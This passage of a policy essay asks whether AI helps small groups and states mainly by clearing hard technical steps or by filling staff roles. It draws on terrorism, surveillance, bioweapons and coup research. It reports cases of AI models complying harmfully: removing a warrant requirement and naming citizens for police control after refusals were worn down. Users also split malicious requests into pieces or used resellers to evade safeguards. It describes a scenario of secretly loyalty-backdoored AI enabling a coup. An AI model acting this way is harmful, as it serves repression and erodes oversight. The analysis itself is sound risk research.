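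The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. AI may have been helping more people to carry out serious attacks, though better detection may also have contributed. The data don't show whether the groups changed in size, because they describe accounts, and one account might belong to a lone criminal or to one member of a large team. A direct test of the role-based view would compare what groups of known size achieved with and without AI, but Anthropic's records don't include group size.

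## What does each approach predict for small groups?

A small group here means a lone person, cell, gang or sect without a state's money, staff or legal protection. Task-based and role-based assessments differ on when AI makes such groups more dangerous and which groups it helps most.

| | Task-based assessment | Role-based assessment |
|---|---|---|
| When the danger grows | Hardly at all until AI gets people past the hard step, then suddenly | Earlier and gradually, as AI fills one position after another |
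| Who gains most | Novices, because there are so many of them | Groups with a skilled core and too few supporting staff |
| What they do with the help | Attempt a rare attack that was out of reach | More of what they already do, such as fraud, hacking and conventional attacks |
| What holds them back | The hard step | Work that needs presence, trust or good judgement |

The two patterns can appear in the same group. Suppose a group needs nine supporting steps for any operation, and a tenth, very hard step only to build a weapon. Three successive AI models improve the supporting steps, and a fourth helps with the hard one.

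| AI model | Chance of success at each supporting step | Chance at the hard step | Ordinary operation succeeds | Weapon project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.01 | 4% | 0.04% |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.01 | 13% | 0.13% |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.01 | 39% | 0.39% |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.5 | 39% | 19% |

An analyst who followed only the weapon project would see almost no effect from the first three models and then a fiftyfold jump in the chance of success from the fourth. But that jump leads to a serious chance only because the earlier models had already improved the supporting steps. If those steps had stayed at 0.7, the fourth model would still have raised the chance fiftyfold, but only to 2%.

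### Novices or the people in the middle

In *The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse* (2024), Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, and his colleagues sorted possible attackers into novices, highly capable individuals and three levels of group. They expected AI to help those in the middle of this range most. They thought novices would fail even with help, and that the most capable groups needed little help, since the Soviet programme could already make pandemic viruses in the 1980s.

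When Moulange defended this view in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested picturing it as an S-curve, with skill along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. One standard version is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*),

where *x* is skill minus the difficulty of the task. If AI adds 2 to *x*, a novice at −6 goes from a 0.2% chance to 1.8%, someone at −1 goes from 27% to 73%, and an expert at 4 goes from 98.2% to 99.8%.

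Who counts as the middle depends on the task. Nobody has yet made mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Wiblin and Moulange agree that AI could put making them within reach of only a state or a top academic laboratory. For the simplest chemical attacks, novices might gain the most from AI.

Moulange could be right about whom AI helps most and Righetti about where most of the newly capable people would come from, because Moulange's argument is about the gain per person and Righetti's model of bioterrorism counts people. Suppose Righetti's 20 million science and engineering graduates are all at −6 on this curve and his 150,000 biology PhDs are all at −1. The same help would then make about 310,000 more graduates and 69,000 more PhDs capable, although each graduate would gain far less than each PhD.

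The evidence for a larger gain in the middle is suggestive but thin. Moulange cites Anthropic's small trials with PhD-level participants. Those who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than those without AI, those who used Claude Opus 4 did noticeably better, and those who used Opus 4.5 came close to the company's threshold for concern. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports a similar pattern from tests in which Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get dangerous help from their models. The models sped up experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and judging strategy badly. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

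Companies argued that AI would help novices first because novices had the most room to improve. Moulange replies that the programming agent Claude Code helps software engineers much more than people who have never written code. He also suspects that companies settled on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit for trials.

So far this is task-based reasoning about a different kind of attacker, but Moulange's argument about autonomy is closer to role-based reasoning. An expert on bacteria who wanted to work with viruses could have an AI system explain virology or do some of the virologist's work. Moulange thinks the second kind of help would let many more people attempt projects that they can't attempt now because they lack one specialist. They also wouldn't have to supervise every step, which might otherwise deter them from starting.

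Moulange and a role-based analyst would both worry about a competent specialist without colleagues. They would disagree about a group that has filled every position but has no very skilled members. The S-curve puts that group in the middle of the curve, where AI helps most. A role-based analyst would find no vacancies to fill and would expect a gain only if AI did the work better than the people already there.

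### Staying hidden with fewer people

A secret group has a further reason to want fewer people, because any of them might expose it. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, whether through arrest, carelessness or a change of heart, and that these risks are independent. The chance that the group stays hidden is then

0.99^(members × years).

A group of fifty people has a 0.08 chance of staying hidden for five years, and a group of ten has a 0.61 chance. If AI let ten people do the work of fifty in the same time, the group would be about seven times as likely to stay hidden.

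The exponent is the number of person-years, so a smaller group is no more likely to stay secret if it takes proportionately longer. Ten people who needed 25 years to do the work of fifty would also have a 0.08 chance. AI improves secrecy only if it reduces the total person-years. It would make little difference to a cell that would have had only four members anyway, because such a cell already has a 0.82 chance of lasting five years.

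The 1% figure is invented and applies equally to founders and recruits. If ten founders each had a 0.5% yearly risk and forty recruits each had 2%, the full group of fifty would have about a 1% chance of staying hidden for five years, compared with 78% for the founders alone. Using one average for everybody would understate the benefit of not recruiting. But many groups divide themselves into cells, so one arrest may expose only a few people.

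Using a company's AI model also adds a risk of detection, because the company may be able to see the work. The table shows the chance that a group of ten stays hidden for five years, given the chance each year that the company notices them and tells the authorities.

| Provider's yearly chance of exposing the group | Chance of staying hidden for five years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.36 |
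| 20% | 0.20 |
| 33% | 0.08 |

Doing without forty people makes the group less likely to be exposed, unless the provider has about a one-in-three chance or more of exposing it each year. But this benefit exists only if the group would otherwise have recruited those people. If a group of ten could never have found forty more, using a provider with a 10% yearly chance of exposing it lowers its chance of staying hidden from 0.61 to 0.36. Role substitution can therefore help a group stay hidden, while role addition makes it more capable but easier to expose.

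Providers don't always identify the people behind an account, and may only be able to ban it. A ban would remove all of a group's AI staff at once, which no single arrest could do to a human staff. The Yemeni rocket cell did, however, keep the software that Claude had already written for it. A group can avoid being identified or banned by a provider if it runs a model on its own machines. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models that anyone could download, many from developers with little incentive to add safeguards. The number of models is weak evidence of their quality, and a group would also need somebody to run the one it chose.

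Jihadist groups are aware of the problem. Broekaert and Clarke report in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that in August 2023 a technology outlet run by Islamic State supporters published advice on using ChatGPT safely. In June 2025, a magazine from Islamic State's Afghan branch cautiously recommended a chatbot whose maker says it doesn't collect personal identifiers.

### What AI can't supply

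Small groups also have to find premises, materials and people willing to do dangerous work. CSIS notes that many terrorist attacks fail through stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and a better plan solves only some of these problems. Juelich describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office, which reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. This is evidence that AI can do a planner's desk work, but the investigators didn't have to rent a building, carry out the plans or cope with the stress of doing so.

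CSIS expects AI to strengthen terrorist finances mainly through fraud, with more convincing scams, fake charities and forged documents. Criminals who specialise in fraud are usually better at it than terrorists, who often lack trained staff. Some of the missing roles are desk jobs that AI could fill, so a role-based analyst might expect terrorists to catch up a little. They would still need someone to receive and move the money.

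Skilled people remain hard to replace in physical work. Islamic State improved its car bombs over several years of trial and error, but Broekaert and Clarke report that their quality fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, largely because so many engineers had died. An AI system could have kept the engineers' written designs but not all the experience they had gained from building and testing the weapons, and the group might have had nobody left who could use the system.

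A group also needs someone who can direct AI well. The Afghan branch's magazine urged supporters to use AI, and once called it a religious duty before issuing a retraction. But Broekaert and Clarke found that its articles showed only a shallow understanding of the technology. One article suggested using it to come up with ideas for a modest-fashion business. Other members may know far more than the magazine's writers, but groups with few technical people will probably be slow to get past asking a chatbot questions.

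Motive is perhaps the strongest limit on mass-casualty attacks. Transformer says the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. According to CSIS, even very violent groups have supporters they don't want to infect. CSIS is more worried about cults and people who want society to collapse, since they have no such supporters.

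Neither approach explains where motive comes from, but the number of positions affects how many people have to share it. Suppose a would-be attacker asks acquaintances to join, one at a time. Each has a 5% chance of agreeing, a 10% chance of going to the police and an 85% chance of refusing and keeping quiet. Of those who either join or go to the police, one in three joins, so the chance of recruiting *k* people before somebody goes to the police is (1/3)^*k*. That is about one in 20,000 for nine recruits and one in 27 for three. If AI filled six of the nine positions, the attacker would be over 700 times as likely to assemble the group. The percentages are invented and the calculation assumes an endless supply of acquaintances, but the example shows how AI could matter even if it taught the attacker nothing about weapons.

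### What forecasters expect

In their CSIS brief, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to reinforce existing trends, including lone-actor violence, decentralised groups and online propaganda. Terrorists tend to stick to familiar weapons because a failed experiment wastes money and can expose the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore predict that less skilled attackers will become modestly more competent, but that few attacks will be highly sophisticated.

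The brief's reasoning is mostly role-based. It covers what an organisation has to do, from recruitment to fundraising, and how AI would help with each task. It concludes that AI may let small groups do what once took larger ones, but that it "does not replace organizational infrastructure". Both can be true if AI can do much of the work in a position without supplying the trust and coordination that hold an organisation together. For biological weapons, the brief uses task-based reasoning and lists the remaining barriers, such as hands-on skill, laboratories and materials.

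A role-based analyst should also consider that easier work may not lead to more harm. CSIS points out that most propaganda fails and that extremists compete for attention with everyone else who publishes online. If AI lets all of them publish more, a terrorist group's audience may not grow. Cyberterrorism is another reason for caution. Politicians have warned of it since at least 2009 and many of the tools have been easy to get, but by May 2026 investigators had not confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

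Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the worst cases more severe, but makes likely ones, such as better propaganda or planning, only moderately more severe. They add that small efficiencies can compound into large effects, which is a role-based argument. For example, if AI raised output by 10% at each of five successive stages of an operation and the gains multiplied, total output would rise by 61%.

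They also describe four phases in how violent groups adopt technology. Groups begin with clumsy experiments, improve through repetition, reach a breakthrough after which effective use rises sharply, and then face countermeasures. So a sudden jump in attacks might come from a group learning to use an old AI model rather than from a new model that can do a hard step.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the most explicit forecast. It examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may occur. Co-author Juelich also interviewed the former Boko Haram members. Stephen Casper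 said in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

The pre-mortem starts from a task-based approach, since it covers the kinds of attack that companies already test their models for. But Casper's prediction about the type of model could come true under either approach, because an open-weight model might coach an attacker through a hard step or run a small group's back office. Casper defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Twelve attacks that each seriously injured ten people would injure 120 in total, but none would meet the casualty threshold. Analysts who wait for a major event could therefore miss the gradual gains that a role-based assessment predicts. An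 opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) makes the related argument that conventional threats should get about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

### Observations that would favour one method

The best evidence would come from comparing when attacks happen with how models score on tests. The task-based view would gain support if a particular kind of attack stayed rare until a model passed a test of the attack's hard step, and then became more common among people who previously couldn't have managed it. The role-based view would gain support if groups did more per member while scores on the hard step stayed flat. For example, if extortion gangs went from three victims a year per member to twelve, using break-in methods that were already common, a task-based analyst would have had no reason to predict the change.

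If court records showed that most people convicted of serious AI-assisted attacks had no relevant training, that would support the focus on novices. If most were trained and had few accomplices, that would support both Moulange and the role-based view. To tell those two views apart, investigators would have to establish whether AI had mainly advised the defendants on the difficult part or done the work of people they lacked.

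Some results would be harder to interpret. If trials found that AI enabled many novices to complete the laboratory work and no attacks followed, the task-based forecast would look too high. The reason might be a lack of supporting staff, as a role-based analyst would suspect, or a lack of motive. More attacks by small groups would also be ambiguous unless investigators knew how many people similar attacks had needed before.

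Evidence from biological attacks is unlikely to show soon which approach predicts better. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, too few to tell whether knowledge is what stops people. Cyberattacks are far more numerous, and investigators can study both successes and failures, so they will probably provide the first good comparison of the two approaches. However, a gang that can try again with another company faces a different problem from a cell that may get only one attempt at a biological attack.

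## What does each approach predict for states?

States can already recruit translators, train engineers and pay scientists for decades, so AI that fills staff positions might seem to offer them much less than it offers a group that can't recruit.

A task-based assessment largely supports this view. If a state already employs good experts, AI helps it past a hard step only if the AI is better than they are. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), point out that weapons programmes solved many of their scientific problems decades ago. Even AI that outperformed every expert might therefore add little to a known type of weapon, so a task-based analyst would expect states to gain mainly when they want something new.

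In a role-based assessment, a state's gain from AI depends on how many people it could otherwise get, how soon and at what price. The approach therefore predicts the largest gains for poor, sanctioned or isolated states. Suppose a project needs ten specialists at $100,000 a year each, and AI can do their work for $200,000 in total. A rich state that could have hired all ten saves $800,000 and gets the same result. A sanctioned state that could find only three can carry out a project it would otherwise have had to abandon. A third state that could also find only three, but could train the other seven in five years, mainly saves time. The approach also predicts gains for rich states in work that nobody could staff at full scale, such as reading everything a population writes.

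### Surveillance with fewer staff

Surveillance has always needed many clerks, translators and analysts, and it provides the clearest evidence so far of how states use AI. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July.

In Mali, one person used Claude as the "primary engineering workforce" for a national surveillance platform. Anthropic thinks this person was an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks and can produce an intelligence file on any phone number. A rich state would have given the job to a software company or its own engineers. Mali might have bought a system from a commercial surveillance vendor, so AI's uplift is the difference between that system and the one the consultant built. The platform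 runs on local models and kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

The report's closest example of AI replacing existing staff is a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. Anthropic says the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. The detailed account describes one operator running four streams of work, with Claude translating, summarising and drafting files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures. It doesn't give the number of analysts who left or show that they left because of AI. There is also no evidence that the investigations were accurate. The office may accept work that a careful employer would reject, because a false accusation harms the person named far more than the office.

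Another operator, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, tried to recruit informants among people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and played the role of an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the deception was convincing. This is role addition, because the operator had no translator. But the operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, and only the Chinese security services could put pressure on those relatives.

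Iran's security agencies used Claude in a much larger organisation. One unit had seven departments and provincial offices, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Its staff used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. A second unit, in Qom, used Claude as its engineering department. According to Anthropic, the two units shared no staff or code, and separately used Claude to fix the same problems with the same central database. AI filled engineering roles in both units, but nobody coordinated their work, which was also a weakness of the Soviet biological programme.

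These operations mostly targeted groups that the same governments had long persecuted. AI seems to have changed how many people the governments could watch, and how many staff they needed, more than whom they wanted to watch. A task-based analyst would find few hard steps in these operations, because a trained person can easily translate a message or summarise an article.

### Biologists with state support

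Anthropic also describes five biology cases, all involving working scientists in regions where it doesn't offer its models. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds the names of their institutions and countries. Their work could lead to medicines or vaccines as well as weapons.

| Research | What Claude did | Who remained |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Safeguards blocked help with a grant application, but Claude later edited research documents | The researchers, with a military institute as the planned site |
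| Bird flu | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design | The researcher, whose group probably had virus samples |
| Pox viruses | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour | Scientists with access to a high-containment laboratory |
| Venoms | Helped to build a database and research software | A researcher in a state-supported programme |
| Toxins | Helped with computer-based design and quarterly progress reports | A researcher in a national programme |

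In the bird flu case, Claude did the work of a junior assistant. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but safeguards on the stronger models limited the project to two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judged the uplift to be small. In the pox virus case, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the contingency plans, which is work for a senior scientist as well as a grant writer. Somebody still had to judge whether the hypothesis was good, persuade a funder and do the experiments.

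This kind of help mostly saves time. If a senior scientist spends a third of the week on applications and reports, AI that did all of that work would leave 50% more time for research. A state with plenty of scientists could get the same increase by hiring, but one with only a few in a particular speciality couldn't. The cases don't show whether either kind of state got more research done, since an application is only a request for money.

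They are also weak evidence of how often states use AI for this kind of research. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company can't see what the same institutions do with other developers' models. Its findings are evidence that scientists with state backing want AI assistants and will evade controls to get them, but not that any of these scientists works on a weapons programme.

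### Weapons programmes and their material limits

AI could share the work of many people in a nuclear programme, including those who search the technical literature, run simulations, plan maintenance and deal with suppliers. But the programme also needs fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible, and large facilities to produce it. Bajema and Zarka regard obtaining this material as the fundamental barrier, because AI can't supply it or replace practical experience in handling it.

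If facilities and material took up six years of a ten-year programme, AI couldn't bring the total below six, however much of the design and administration it did. A state might still be glad to save two years, especially if that gave its rivals less time to discover the programme.

Bajema and Zarka based their conclusions on a year of interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions, with between 17 and 53 experts answering most of the core ones. The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", and would help most where expertise and resources already exist. But in their more detailed findings on nuclear weapons, Bajema and Zarka expect limited benefits for states that have already perfected their designs, and potentially larger ones for newcomers, which could use AI to make sense of technical data, automate manufacturing and find suppliers.

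Both findings can be right. A newcomer has more vacancies for AI to fill, but can't use much of the extra staff time until it has facilities and material, while an established programme can use even a small improvement at once. The survey predates the models in Anthropic's 2026 biology cases. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, so they may know less about which staff an isolated programme lacks.

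AI can also create vacancies. A state that builds its own specialised models needs people who understand both AI and weapons science, and Bajema and Zarka note that these skills rarely exist in the same team. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report based on workshops with over 300 participants, finds that many public organisations are short of people with both technical and operational knowledge, and so depend on contractors and a few specialists. Ready-made models reduce this problem. The rocket cell in Yemen, for instance, used an ordinary commercial product to do the work of software engineers.

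The main limit on state biological weapons programmes may be the weapons' lack of military use, which Cross and Carus emphasise, rather than a shortage of staff or material. They count at most ten state programmes active at any one time, a peak reached in the late 1970s, and find no increase since then despite the advances in biology. Most programmes after the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and concentrated on assassination, which doesn't need a large staff.

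If they are right, AI that reduced a programme's staff from 100 to 50 would ease a constraint that wasn't stopping any state. A cheaper programme might still tempt a government that sees a small benefit in having one. Having fewer staff would also make the programme easier to hide. Cross and Carus say that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect covert biological programmes, especially small ones, because the research looks so much like civilian science.

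### Employees who refuse, leak or defect

A state's employees can also obstruct it by refusing an order, telling a journalist about it or leaving for another country. A task-based analyst would see no loss when AI takes over their work, because refusing isn't one of the tasks. A list of positions shows which ones are filled by people, and the work might stop at any of those.

The surveillance platform in Mali is a small example. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes intelligence files. Someone on a team of engineers might have objected or kept a record of who gave the instruction, and the consultant avoided that risk by using Claude.

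People also question machines. FAS recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 disregarded a false warning from his country's satellites that missiles had been launched at it. Leaving a person in such a position may not preserve this check. FAS warns that people under time pressure tend to defer to AI, and can lose the skills needed to catch its mistakes.

AI can refuse too, but users can sometimes get past its refusals. Claude declined to help the recruiter in the Syrian operation with covert interrogation. In another Chinese case, it refused to produce a weekly report for officials who suppress dissent, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. An Iranian user had nine of ten openly malicious requests refused, then had more success by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. Soviet managers did something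 similar with people, letting most of Biopreparat's scientists believe that their research was basic or defensive.

An employee who refuses a request remembers it and can warn others, whereas a user can often rephrase a request that an AI system has refused and try again. But the company that runs the system may monitor its use. Anthropic banned these users, shared information with authorities or other companies in many of the cases, and published an account of what the users had done. A state that uses a foreign company's AI therefore risks being exposed by that company, as a gang does, unless the state runs a model itself.

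Human disobedience can also advance a weapons programme. Cross and Carus mention that the SS pursued biological weapons against Hitler's explicit orders, and that influential scientific advisers persuaded several governments to start programmes with only vague ideas about their use. Perfectly obedient AI staff would have obeyed Hitler and dropped the SS project, and AI advisers without ambitions of their own might never have proposed the other programmes.

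### Coups without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, applies the argument about refusal to the most extreme case. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. Forethought argues that a leader could escape this check by replacing these people with AI loyal to one person, so that a coup would need very few human supporters, or none.

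Forethought identifies three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, with no clear rule for what it should do when an order is illegal. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to that person and have them pass the loyalty on to later generations, until armed forces unknowingly buy AI that shares it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or develop weapons. After a coup, AI workers would make strikes less effective, and the new ruler could eventually dispense with the people who had helped.

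Suppose a plot needs twenty commanders, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty go along is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If copies of one AI model replace them, and that model also has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance rises to 90%, because every copy makes the same decision. The single model would be a better check than the twenty commanders only if it refused more than 88% of the time. If four independent models each did the work of five commanders, with the same 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all go along would be 66%. This supports Forethought's recommendation that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. Real commanders don't decide independently, though, because many would wait to see what the others did.

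Forethought accepted in April 2025 that the necessary AI didn't exist. Its argument assumed systems that surpass the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Human troops could still resist until armed forces use such robots widely. Forethought replies that coup plotters wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

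The ruler would also depend on whoever supplies the AI. FAS describes how governments and armed forces rely on commercial cloud services, data centres, imported hardware and a steady power supply, any of which an opponent could disrupt. It also mentions the dispute that broke out in February 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

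The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. A supplier can therefore refuse a government much as an employee can, but the government can look for another supplier. Dependence on suppliers offers little protection in Forethought's second scenario, where the supplier is the plotter.

The engineers who maintain the AI could also refuse. There would be far fewer of them than soldiers, so a ruler would have fewer people to win over, but each would be harder to replace. Courts, legislatures and rival agencies would remain too, and Forethought expects pressure on developers to make AI obey the law. It fears that this pressure would weaken in a war or emergency, when a government could argue that rapid deployment was necessary.

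The cases from 2026 support only a much weaker version of this account. In them, a few officials or contractors used AI to do surveillance work that would otherwise need a larger staff. None of the cases involved AI replacing the police who would question or arrest the people named in the files. A government that used AI this way would depend somewhat less on clerks who might refuse to do the work, but it would still have to persuade any police who might refuse.

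### The gap between states and small groups

Whether AI brings small groups closer to states depends on how much AI each can get and on what else the work requires. Suppose a state has 1,000 people working on an activity and a small group has ten. The table shows the output of each, where one unit is the work of one person without AI.

| What AI adds | State | Small group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
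| Nothing | 1,000 | 10 | 100 to 1 |
| The work of 100 people for each | 1,100 | 110 | 10 to 1 |
| Ten times the output per person | 10,000 | 100 | 100 to 1 |
| The same, but with facilities for only 5,000 and 20 | 5,000 | 20 | 250 to 1 |
| The work of 100,000 people for the state and 100 for the group | 101,000 | 110 | About 920 to 1 |

AI narrows the gap between a small group and a state most when both have the same cheap tools and the work needs little else, as in some kinds of hacking. It widens the gap when the state already has laboratories and factories that it couldn't fully staff, or when it buys far more AI. In every row after the first, though, the small group can do more than it could before, and even a thousandfold increase in a government's capability doesn't make a hospital safer from a gang's attack.

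FAS expects capabilities that once belonged to advanced states to spread, and AI to reduce the organisational work behind complex operations. For attacks with radioactive material, it thinks non-state groups would then be limited mainly by access to the material rather than by knowledge and coordination. Major powers would keep their advantage in resources. This prediction is compatible with Bajema and Zarka's view of AI as an accelerator, because the groups with the most unfilled positions usually have the fewest facilities.

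AI could help a poor government catch up with a rich one in surveillance, as it may have done in Mali. But the isolated states that stand to gain most from extra staff are also the targets of supplier restrictions and export controls. Chinese, Russian and Iranian users in Anthropic's cases had to get around its regional restrictions, some through resellers. These barriers are far from secure. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind one reseller that served virologists, the reseller's operator regained access within days.

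States can also use AI to find small groups. The previous section's hypothetical group of ten had a 0.61 chance of staying hidden for five years if each member had a 1% yearly chance of exposing it. If a state's AI surveillance raised that risk to 5%, the group's chance of staying hidden would fall to 0.08, the same as for a group of fifty under the old surveillance. The group would lose all the secrecy it gained by using AI instead of forty more recruits. Dissidents, who were among the main targets in the surveillance cases of 2026, would face the same increase in risk.

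## What would a role-based assessment change in testing and safeguards?

An AI system that can do office work helps almost any organisation that needs it done, so a role-based assessment might flag every capable model and leave developers with no usable threshold for extra safeguards. Evidence from lawful businesses supports this objection. In a study of nearly 95,000 US startups described by UNC Kenan-Flagler, generative AI helped companies raise money and reach key milestones with fewer workers. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, mentions a field services startup that rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff as a sequence of AI modules. A gang could presumably do much the same, but no developer would hold back a model because it can do ordinary office tasks such as bookkeeping well.

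The best reply is to measure the change in what a specified organisation can achieve. An analyst would specify the group's size, skills, budget and goal, then estimate how much more it could do with the model. A developer might set the threshold at a model that lets a group of five complete twice as many operations a year without recruiting. The hypothetical purchasing office would not reach that threshold if it used AI to make the same number of purchases with fewer clerks.

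Organisations don't automatically achieve more when AI can do their staff's tasks. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found no detectable average effect on the businesses of Kenyan entrepreneurs who were randomly chosen to receive an assistant built on GPT-4. In *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), 515 startups all received AI models and technical training, but a random group also saw case studies of firms that had reorganised their work around AI. That group completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the other startups, while its demand for labour didn't change. Because the same models produced different results depending on what the firms knew about using them, a role-based threshold can't be defined by the model alone.

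The result also depends on the baseline. If each new model raises a group's output by 20% over the last one, no single release comes close to doubling it, but five in a row multiply it by about 2.5. A fixed baseline would show this cumulative gain, but every good model would eventually cross a threshold measured from it. Developers can therefore measure achievement to learn how much ordinary help adds to the output of a particular kind of group, but the result gives no reason to refuse that help to everyone. A role-based threshold makes more sense as a trigger for closer attention to customers than as a reason to withhold a model.

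### Single requests and whole accounts

Safeguards that block or allow each request based on its content suit dangerous tasks, because the request itself is evidence of the danger. OpenAI designed its safeguards for GPT-5.6 on the view that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and put barriers along that chain. Such a barrier can stop an attack even if nobody knows who the attacker is, but it can also obstruct lawful work. The cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can create friction.

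Ordinary work for a dangerous employer may contain nothing to block. Anthropic says the requests in the Moscow procurement case looked "individually mundane". The same report describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The studio paid real people to make the video calls, and it had about one real profile for every three AI ones. Its instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money.

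Many weak signals can add up to strong evidence. Suppose one business account in 100,000 belongs to an illicit purchasing office, and an illicit office is 1.1 times as likely as a lawful one to send each request the account makes. One request would barely change the probability that the account is illicit, but if the requests were independent, 100 would raise it to 12% and 150 to 94%. Real requests from one office resemble one another, so the evidence would build up more slowly. If lawful and illicit offices sent identical requests, the provider could not tell them apart that way and would have to learn something about the customer instead.

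Developers already use some account-level evidence. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful uses) from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic blocks prohibited hacking requests as they arrive, has a verification programme for network defenders, and is developing ways to detect long sequences of actions that AI carries out by itself.

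### What the checks cost

| Check | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Account history, using stored data | A pattern across many requests | Somebody has to keep private conversations |
| Customer's identity and business | A stated use that doesn't fit the business | Paperwork, and possible conflict with privacy rules |
| Institution | Whether the work fits its mission and who supervises it | Independent and small-scale users may struggle to qualify |
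| Trusted-user programme | Enough about a user to justify lifting some restrictions | Delay, and power for whoever decides whom to trust |

Anthropic's recent experience shows how hard it is to store data in a way customers accept. In June 2026, it began keeping businesses' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers whose conversations it had not previously stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that no employee can read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged ones, and a log records each time they do. Many businesses in regulated industries still found the policy difficult, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company was backing away from it.

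According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule remains the default, but eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without it for their own internal work. Under the planned replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can store the data, and its own staff review whatever the automated monitoring flags. This review could reveal the use of a stolen password or a dishonest employee. It protects much less if the customer itself is the hostile organisation, so it depends on someone having checked the customer first.

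*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes such a check for buyers of computing power. The customer declares its line of business and intended use, and the checker compares the declaration with company registers and financial statements. The paper treats this as one layer of enforcement rather than the main defence against determined adversaries. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider similar checks by cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules.

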